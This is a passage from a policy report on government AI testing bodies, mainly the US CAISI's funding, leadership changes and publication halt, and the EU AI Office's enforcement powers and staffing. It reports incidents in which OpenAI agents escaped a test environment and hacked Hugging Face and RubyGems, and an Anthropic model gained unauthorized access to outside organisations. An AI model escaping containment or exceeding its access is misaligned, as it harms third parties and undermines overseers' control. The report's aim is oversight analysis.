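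Some of the institute's supporters were pleased that it survived. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited bipartisan support and said lawmakers now had to give the center enough resources and authority. Lutnick could have closed the institute, which no statute protected, but he kept it and shifted its emphasis toward national security and foreign models. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

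In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organizations attached to the former institute. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists measurement, innovation and adoption as the consortium's new concerns.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Experience at a frontier company is one of the best qualifications for testing frontier models, so treating it as a political liability narrows an already small field of candidates.

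Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while still running the rest of the agency, which has a 2026 budget of about $1.85 billion. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had still not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

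By then, the White House had become involved in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says this began around April, when Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center jointly.

### What the tests rest on

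The center has no statutory authority over AI companies, so it tests their models by voluntary agreement. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force, but the Miami Herald reported that the parties had renegotiated them. NIST explained, in Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), that the terms now matched directives from Lutnick and the White House's AI Action Plan.

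These agreements survived a change of president, which suggests that voluntary access can last. But the public knows little about the terms. Transformer reported that the department took down a section of its website about the three new agreements the same month, without giving a reason.

Companies have several reasons to cooperate with the center. Government testers have access to classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. Federal agencies are also large customers, and NIST lists an agreement for the center to help evaluate AI systems that the General Services Administration buys for other agencies. The strongest reason may be that refusing the center's tests, though legal, could antagonize Commerce Department officials, who have powers the center lacks. In 2026 the department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

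The Mythos episode also shows how little the center's findings can matter. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to shape the decision, and the evaluations had little effect on it. The government had the technical skill it needed and a legal power to act, but no rule tied its use of that power to the center's findings.

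### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that assigned central testing tasks to other agencies. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) describes the main tasks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to build "a classified benchmarking process" to measure how well advanced models can hack. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

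A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had reined in the center, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June about reports that the center had been directed to stop publishing its findings. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Cairncross among the officials responsible. The site is obscure, but the claim is consistent with Budd's decision to write to Cairncross. The article also says the center had already published more than 40 evaluations, which looks doubtful because Budd's letter cites only two, both of DeepSeek models. The larger figure may include tests that the center never made public.

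Secrecy has reasonable arguments in its favor. The UK institute also keeps its most dangerous results private, and the NSA has experts and classified knowledge that a small standards office lacks. Budd accepted most of this but still asked the White House to let the center publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had warned American businesses away from unsafe software. Publication also lets outside experts find flaws in a test that the center might otherwise keep using for years.

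The order makes it harder to say how much technical capacity the United States has. The NSA is a large, old agency with staff who already hold security clearances and its own AI security center. Counting only the Commerce Department's testers would understate American capacity, perhaps by a lot. But outsiders can find almost no dated events from the classified work to compare with Britain's.

The wider testing framework is also secret. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information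 on AI Testing Framework* reports. Voters and most researchers therefore do not know exactly what the government expects of AI companies, though the companies themselves may.

### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the center's third name. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and an order directed the executive branch to use it. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order and a new task force also named for super intelligence.

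On 12 October Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Four weeks later, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The center formally remains part of Commerce.

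Critics of the move fear that political staff will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. A finding that a popular American model is dangerous could hurt a company friendly with the White House, or slow the US in a race with China that the president wants to win. A testing body inside a standards agency has some distance from such pressures. Much of the center's credibility with outsiders comes from the reputation for impartial measurement that NIST has built over more than a century.

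Others expect the move to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They can point to the Mythos affair, in which the center's distance from the White House made it irrelevant, and to the UK institute, which benefited from being close to the prime minister and kept publishing findings about American models.

So far, more evidence supports the worried reading. If The Information's account is right, Kratsios and Cairncross have shared in managing the center since about April. In that time it has lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, and it has had no confirmed increase in its appropriation. Some of this might have happened anyway, and a few months is a short time to judge by. The president's budget request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027, will be a fairer test because officials are preparing it under the new arrangement.

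### Ten million dollars

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST, the center's parent agency, had $55 million for all its AI research that year, according to a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), so the center received less than a fifth of that money.

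The center can spend somewhat more than its appropriation because it also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which it is spending over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, counts half of that loan in its total of about $15 million for 2026. ABC News puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the center's funding. The two comparisons differ because only Transformer's includes the loan.

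IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for compute or contractors. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times the center's staff, which also suggests that the center has a few dozen people. The maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington is about $195,000, almost exactly the same as the British institute's maximum, although NIST can pay more under special authorities. The two therefore differ in size mainly because of their budgets, and only slightly because of the pay they can offer.

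For fiscal 2027, the administration asked to increase the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST (2026), a budget presentation from June. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, puts the new total at $27 million. The difference is almost certainly $947,000 in routine cost adjustments, which NIST includes in the center's budget and the committee does not. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts. If most of them went to the center, it could roughly double in size.

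| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| About $15 million | Money available in 2026, with the loan |
| $20 million | Authorization in the House bill, 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a center with limited tasks |
| $27 million to $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center |
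| Close to $100 million | Rep. Jay Obernolte's estimate |

Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors the main bill on the center, told a hearing in July that the center's true need would be "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios, the witness, agreed that the center could use more resources but did not endorse a figure. Obernolte had conceded in June that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed.

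IFP based its $84 million estimate on a list of tasks, which makes it easier to check than Obernolte's round number. IFP is not neutral, since it also signed the coalition letter asking for more money, but its estimate may still be too low. IFP assumes that a finished set of tests can run for many years without major updates, so the center could build the tests once and then move the engineers to other work. Hacking tests have become outdated much faster. By July 2026, four released American models had completed the 32-step network attack that the UK institute used as a demanding test that spring. If engineers have to keep replacing tests, the center will need them permanently.

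Congress does not seem to have provided the increase. By mid-June the House had marked up a spending bill with $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programs, which include the center, though the total does not show the center's share. The amount was slightly less than the administration wanted and 14% below the 2026 level, so extra money for the center would have to come from other laboratory work. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and five weeks later ABC News still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a stopgap that keeps agencies near the previous year's level and makes it hard for them to start anything new.

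### The bills to write the center into law

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give the center its first statutory basis. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise that sum to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule capped what the committee could authorize at $20 million, which probably mattered more to the withdrawal than any doubt about the center's needs. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

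Obernolte withdrew another amendment, which would have lifted a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. That cap could be as serious a limit as money, because once its specialist posts were filled, even a fully funded center would have to buy any further expertise from contractors.

After committee approval, the bill must still pass the full House and the Senate before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors will have to start again in the next one. A broader discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million but also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats objected to the override, and the draft stalled. Giving the center a legal basis is popular in both parties and fairly cheap, so supporters may do better to keep it separate from the dispute over state laws.

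The narrower bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the center or strip it of its tasks. It would not require companies to hand over models, and the center's funding would still depend on annual appropriations. Congress established the Office of Technology Assessment by statute but stopped funding it in 1995. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and staff who work on nuclear weapons. That could give the center more compute and classified expertise, but it would also disrupt the work of a team of a few dozen people and might drive some of them away.

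### Auditors in place of officials

In September 2026, after alarming incidents involving AI agents, the White House turned to AI companies to oversee themselves. They signed the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of the month, and Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

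The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it has to check. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises. The center is an obvious candidate to check the audits, but it would need more staff to take on six large companies.

The Obernolte and Trahan draft would connect the two systems by requiring frontier companies to use licensed auditors and putting the center in charge of the licenses. Companies could still ignore an auditor's recommendations. Without a license or a public standard, firms of very different ability could count as auditors under the Accord.

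### What the center still produces

The halt to publication was never complete. On 23 July 2026, six weeks after reports of the halt, the center and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment came out a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make the model work. A developer cannot withdraw a model once others have downloaded its weights.

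NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Another test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers called the results preliminary and based their overall score for the model's hacking ability on the Chrome test alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run.

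This testing was much harder than the 40 public challenges of 2024, and the center carried it out in the month its director resigned. British testers shared the work, so it is hard to know how much the center could have done alone. The center may still publish unflattering results about Chinese models, but its known work since June includes no new assessment devoted to an American model. The Kimi report includes American models only as a comparison, mostly as an unnamed group.

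The rest of the center's recent work is mostly methods and guidance. In October 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing advice on preparing for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). The same month, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognized the possible danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, which began in February 2025. Twenty months is a long time in this field, but the agreement continued while the center went through dismissals and changes of director and was renamed twice.

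On 24 November the center released draft guidance on human uplift studies, the trial-like tests that the UK institute also uses. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Such guidance, like the Inspect software, can stay useful after its writers leave.

The center also kept some of those people. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, more than two years after joining, and Transformer reports that many regard the center's technical talent as among the best in Washington. But OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The center may have reported findings privately, which could explain part of the difference. But its team is a third the size of the UK institute's and has about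 a sixth of the money, so it would probably find fewer flaws however good its members were.

Kratsios told Congress in July that he wanted talented people to come to the center for "tours of duty" and that competing with private employers took money. Money would help, but anyone considering the job of director also knows that the last director to come from a frontier company held it for four days.

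## The EU AI Office, which received legal powers before it had enough staff

Britain and the United States set up teams to test AI models without giving the teams legal power over the companies. The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, which set 2 August 2026 as the date when the EU AI Office could begin to investigate and fine developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had two years to find people who could do the work. On that date, the office had about 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety.

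### The timetable in the AI Act

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commission launches the AI Office, and the Act enters into force in August |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain harmful AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies releasing new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models on sale before August 2025 |
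| 2 December 2027 | Most rules on high-risk AI systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations and left them vague, so a voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. Gardhouse and colleagues report that drafting the code took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, weeks before the rules began to apply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

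Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as large-scale hacking or loss of human control, must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. They have to notify the office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for this category. The UK institute has no right to receive such early warnings.

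Under the Code, these developers must also send the office a report on each model's test results and safeguards by the time the model goes on sale. But a company acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late, and no model needs the office's approval before release. Even with its full powers, the office may therefore not see the test results until three weeks after release.

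Companies that ignored these duties between August 2025 and August 2026 faced no fine from the office, which spent the year collecting documents and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the office's "first tool of choice", even now that it can compel answers.

### Mythos, four months too early

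The year without enforcement mattered most in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. The UK institute published its findings on the model within six days. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández adds in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Virkkunen pointed out that information requests and, where necessary, model access would become mandatory only in August.

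The AI Office could have asked for access to Mythos that spring, but Anthropic could have refused without risking a fine. An offer to ENISA also falls well short of a test by the AI Office, and neither body appears to have published any findings on the model. Britain, which has no frontier AI law, had examined Mythos before the EU could demand to see it. Anthropic probably had less reason to volunteer the model to the AI Office, which was about to gain enforcement powers over AI companies, than to the UK institute, which had shown companies that its tests were useful to them.

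Having the powers earlier might not have settled the matter. Anthropic could have argued that a model it was withholding from the public was not yet on the EU market, and so not yet subject to the Act. By the autumn, lawyers were making a similar argument about other models.

### How a case proceeds

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence of steps, each usually taken when the previous one fails.

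| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss compliance with the company | Regular since August 2025 |
| Information request (Article 91) | Require documents and answers | First used on 24 August 2026 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
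| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

If talks do not resolve a concern, the office sends the company a request for information. A company that ignores it receives a second request and can face a fine if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

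The office can evaluate the model if the documents don't settle the question or if the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, issues a formal alert. The office may appoint independent experts to run the tests, and the Commission can fine a company that denies them access.

If the Commission finds non-compliance or serious risk, it can require specific safeguards or, in the extreme case, have the model taken off the European market. The company can often avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. EU competition cases can end the same way.

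Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so a case does not have to wait for national regulators, whose uneven resources have slowed enforcement of the EU's privacy law. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Commission needs national authorities for any physical coercion, and no European authority can search an office in San Francisco. The office's power over an American developer therefore depends on fines and on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe.

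### What the office has done since August

The office sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Some leading developers received no security questions, because the Commission had already been in close talks with them.

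On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The only known enforcement at that point was letters asking for information.

The office then turned to the summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

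In November, the Commission sent a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies had answered by 24 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The Commission refused to publish the number of incidents.

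On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found either company in breach.

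OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defense, because the Act exempts research. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not police testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the European market, where Hugging Face has customers.

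The Commission's official position, as it told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, goes further and holds that developers' duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run to its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, explained to Soares that this is open to dispute because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. If courts accept Scannell's reading, the office could lose much of its authority over models that companies are still testing. The summer's incidents showed that such models can already harm outsiders.

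### Filled, temporary and proposed posts

In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Those two teams do most of the work of supervising general-purpose models and together make up about half the office.

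Virkkunen told Parliament in a reply that the safety team had over 40 people, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 in late July. A few departures, or a different way of counting support staff, could explain the difference.

The Commission has also proposed 38 additional enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The existing safety team also has 38 members, so the two figures are easy to confuse. 黃 describes the 38 posts as an expansion that has already taken place, but Soares makes clear that they were a proposal.

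If the budget pays for all 38 and they all join the safety and compliance teams, those teams will have 110 people, still well below what some outsiders recommend. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200.

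Some of the filled posts are temporary. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024. The Commission advertised those jobs for contract agents, who work on fixed terms and can generally stay in a Commission department for no more than six years. A team of only contract agents, hired at an even rate, would have to replace at least a sixth of its members every year even if nobody resigned. The total of 145 includes both permanent officials and contract agents, so it does not show how many of the office's specialists will eventually have to leave.

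The office has grown slowly. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, but by the following July it had added at most about 20. The UK institute told Transformer that it employed around 250 people in August 2025. About 90 of them were technical staff, more than twice the number of people in the AI Office's safety team. The New York Times later put the institute's staff at roughly 100, but that figure almost certainly counted only technical staff.

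### Why hiring was slow

The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. The top salary is about $75,000 below the UK institute's maximum, although EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap in take-home pay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but do not compete with what AI specialists can earn. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to improve an offer.

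Pay can explain only part of the difference from Britain, because the UK institute also pays far less than the companies do. The rule that Commission staff must be EU citizens probably matters at least as much. It excludes most of the Americans, Canadians, Indians and Chinese who work in the field and, since Brexit, most British researchers. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical roles.

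Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that there are very few AI experts with European nationality. Many of them have moved to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

Managers also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires this and suspects that the pressure comes from an unspoken political wish. The effect is hard to measure, but when only a handful of people in Europe have the right skills, any preference about nationality further reduces the number of candidates.

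Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment until 30 July 2026, about 19 months later and three days before the enforcement powers began. The safety unit also had no permanent head in the autumn of 2025, after the duties on companies had taken effect.

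The UK institute also had more money and independence. Transformer compares its initial £100 million with €46.5 million for the AI Office. It quotes Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who credits the institute's freedom from much of Westminster's bureaucracy. The Taskforce, however, had followed the same rules as the rest of government.

The office recruited some of the people it wanted. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the first member of the safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025. In a team of about 40, each departure removes a noticeable share of the technical knowledge.

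The Commission has told critics that the office established the "structures and competencies" it needed before August. In a reply to Parliament, Virkkunen stressed the technical backgrounds of the safety unit's staff, particularly in cybersecurity. That background is useful for checking whether a company protects its models from theft, but it does not show that the unit can run a difficult evaluation of a frontier model. The office has not yet published such an evaluation.

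### Borrowed expertise

The law allows the office to bring in skills it lacks, mainly from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel. It can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and its members can carry out evaluations for the office.

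Sixty experts outnumber the safety team, but they are advisers with other careers, so the office cannot rely on them as it would on 60 employees. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Qualified evaluators can also expect offers of work from the companies, and the office will have to check for conflicts of interest before it sends them a model's source code.

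The new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford professor who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. He will support the office's testing and evaluation. ENISA and the cybersecurity unit in the Commission's digital department can help with hacking risks.

The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These could prove to be among its most useful measures. An engineer inside a company may know that it skipped a test or failed to report an incident, which even a skilled outside tester would struggle to discover.

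None of these arrangements supplies compute, and Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts about the office's plans for obtaining it also apply to outside evaluators. Outside experts take much of what they learn with them when an assignment ends.

### Do deadlines create capacity?

A legal deadline puts a different kind of pressure on a government than an annual budget or a new minister does. The pressure seems to have worked to some extent for the AI Office. The Scientific Panel's first meeting, the adviser's appointment and the proposal for 38 more posts came in the last weeks or months before August 2026. Without the deadline, the Commission could have put off each of them for another year.

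The office also used its legal powers to get information that companies had not volunteered. When it found their voluntary documents inadequate, it demanded better answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic replied. The UK institute had no such power in September, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. A regulator can make better use of a legal deadline if it starts hiring well before the law takes effect, as Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, did for online safety.

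Skeptics can reply that a regulator still has to check the answers it receives. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI did not file the incident report that the Act required, and the Commission acknowledged the omission, according to Soares. A reporting duty works badly if companies can miss reports and the regulator has no independent way to notice.

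In November The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups made this case in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things like compute use and test results. The signatories still want full enforcement, but they say the office needs more capacity to make it meaningful, and few defenders of the Act would disagree.

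The rules on high-risk systems are better evidence for the skeptics. They cover AI used in sensitive areas such as education and the courts, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies did not expect to finish until the last quarter of 2026, after the rules were due to apply.

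The EU postponed the deadline instead. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave final approval on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before most of the rules would have taken effect. Those rules will now start 16 months late. Gardhouse and colleagues identify the late standards as a key factor in the delay.

Checking compliance will still be hard once the standards are finished. The standards describe how to measure a system's accuracy but set no minimum, and companies will assess most high-risk systems themselves. Even deciding which systems count as high-risk is hard. In one study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

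The same amending law gave the AI Office the added task of supervising AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. Some of the 38 proposed posts may therefore go to tasks that the office did not have when Voss and others first called for more staff.

The deadline for general-purpose models held because the Commission could meet it with its own officials, even if it had too few. The high-risk deadline depended on standards bodies that the Commission does not control and on authorities in 27 countries. In July 2026, the Commission was still urging member states to designate those authorities properly and give them enough resources. A legal deadline can push an institution to organize its existing staff, but it cannot quickly create specialists or make other organizations work faster.

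It also cannot guarantee that officials will use their powers. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a similar response. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the office has the powers it needs but that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and technical expertise.

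The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests how quickly the AI Office might act. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph notes that the team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition enforcement. If the Commission opens investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by January, the AI Office will have moved at a broadly similar pace with fewer people. It can open those cases with lawyers and documents, but it will need to run its own evaluation if the companies dispute what their models can do.

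## AI safety institutes in Asia, Canada, Australia and elsewhere

Since February 2024, at least eight more countries have gained an AI safety institute or something close to one. Their mandates and starting dates are similar, but their hosts, budgets and legal powers differ widely, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of age from the effects of money and design. Japan's experience suggests that capacity does not come with time alone. Its institute is the oldest of the eight, but two years after it opened, the Japanese government concluded that the institute could not evaluate AI models.

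| Country | Launch | Host | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | A government IT agency, with 12 ministries and agencies taking part | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion | 31 in April 2026 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host center from 2022 | — |
| Canada | November 2024 | The federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years | — |
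| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research laboratory | — | 8 at launch, about 30 planned |
| India | January 2025 | The IT ministry, with universities | — | — |
| France | January 2025 | The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | — | — |
| China | February 2025 | An association of universities and laboratories | — | — |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, opened 2026 | The industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | — |

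A dash marks an unconfirmed figure, which the government may well have published.

### Japan

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's AI Safety Institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. Japan could move that fast because it used an existing agency. The institute's secretariat sits inside IPA, a government IT agency, and 12 ministries and agencies and five related organizations take part, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

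*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026), a plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the country's AI Safety Institute, is frank about the institute's weaknesses. The institute had 31 staff, including people who also held posts elsewhere, and lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations. It could not direct the national research laboratories it worked with, so it used whatever they produced. NEC and other contractors built an automated testing tool that the institute released under its own name. Nobody at the institute was checking models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. It mostly wrote guides for companies on subjects such as red-teaming.

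The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute also blames its own structure, which a bigger budget would not fix. The institute is a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information, and its decisions pass through several layers.

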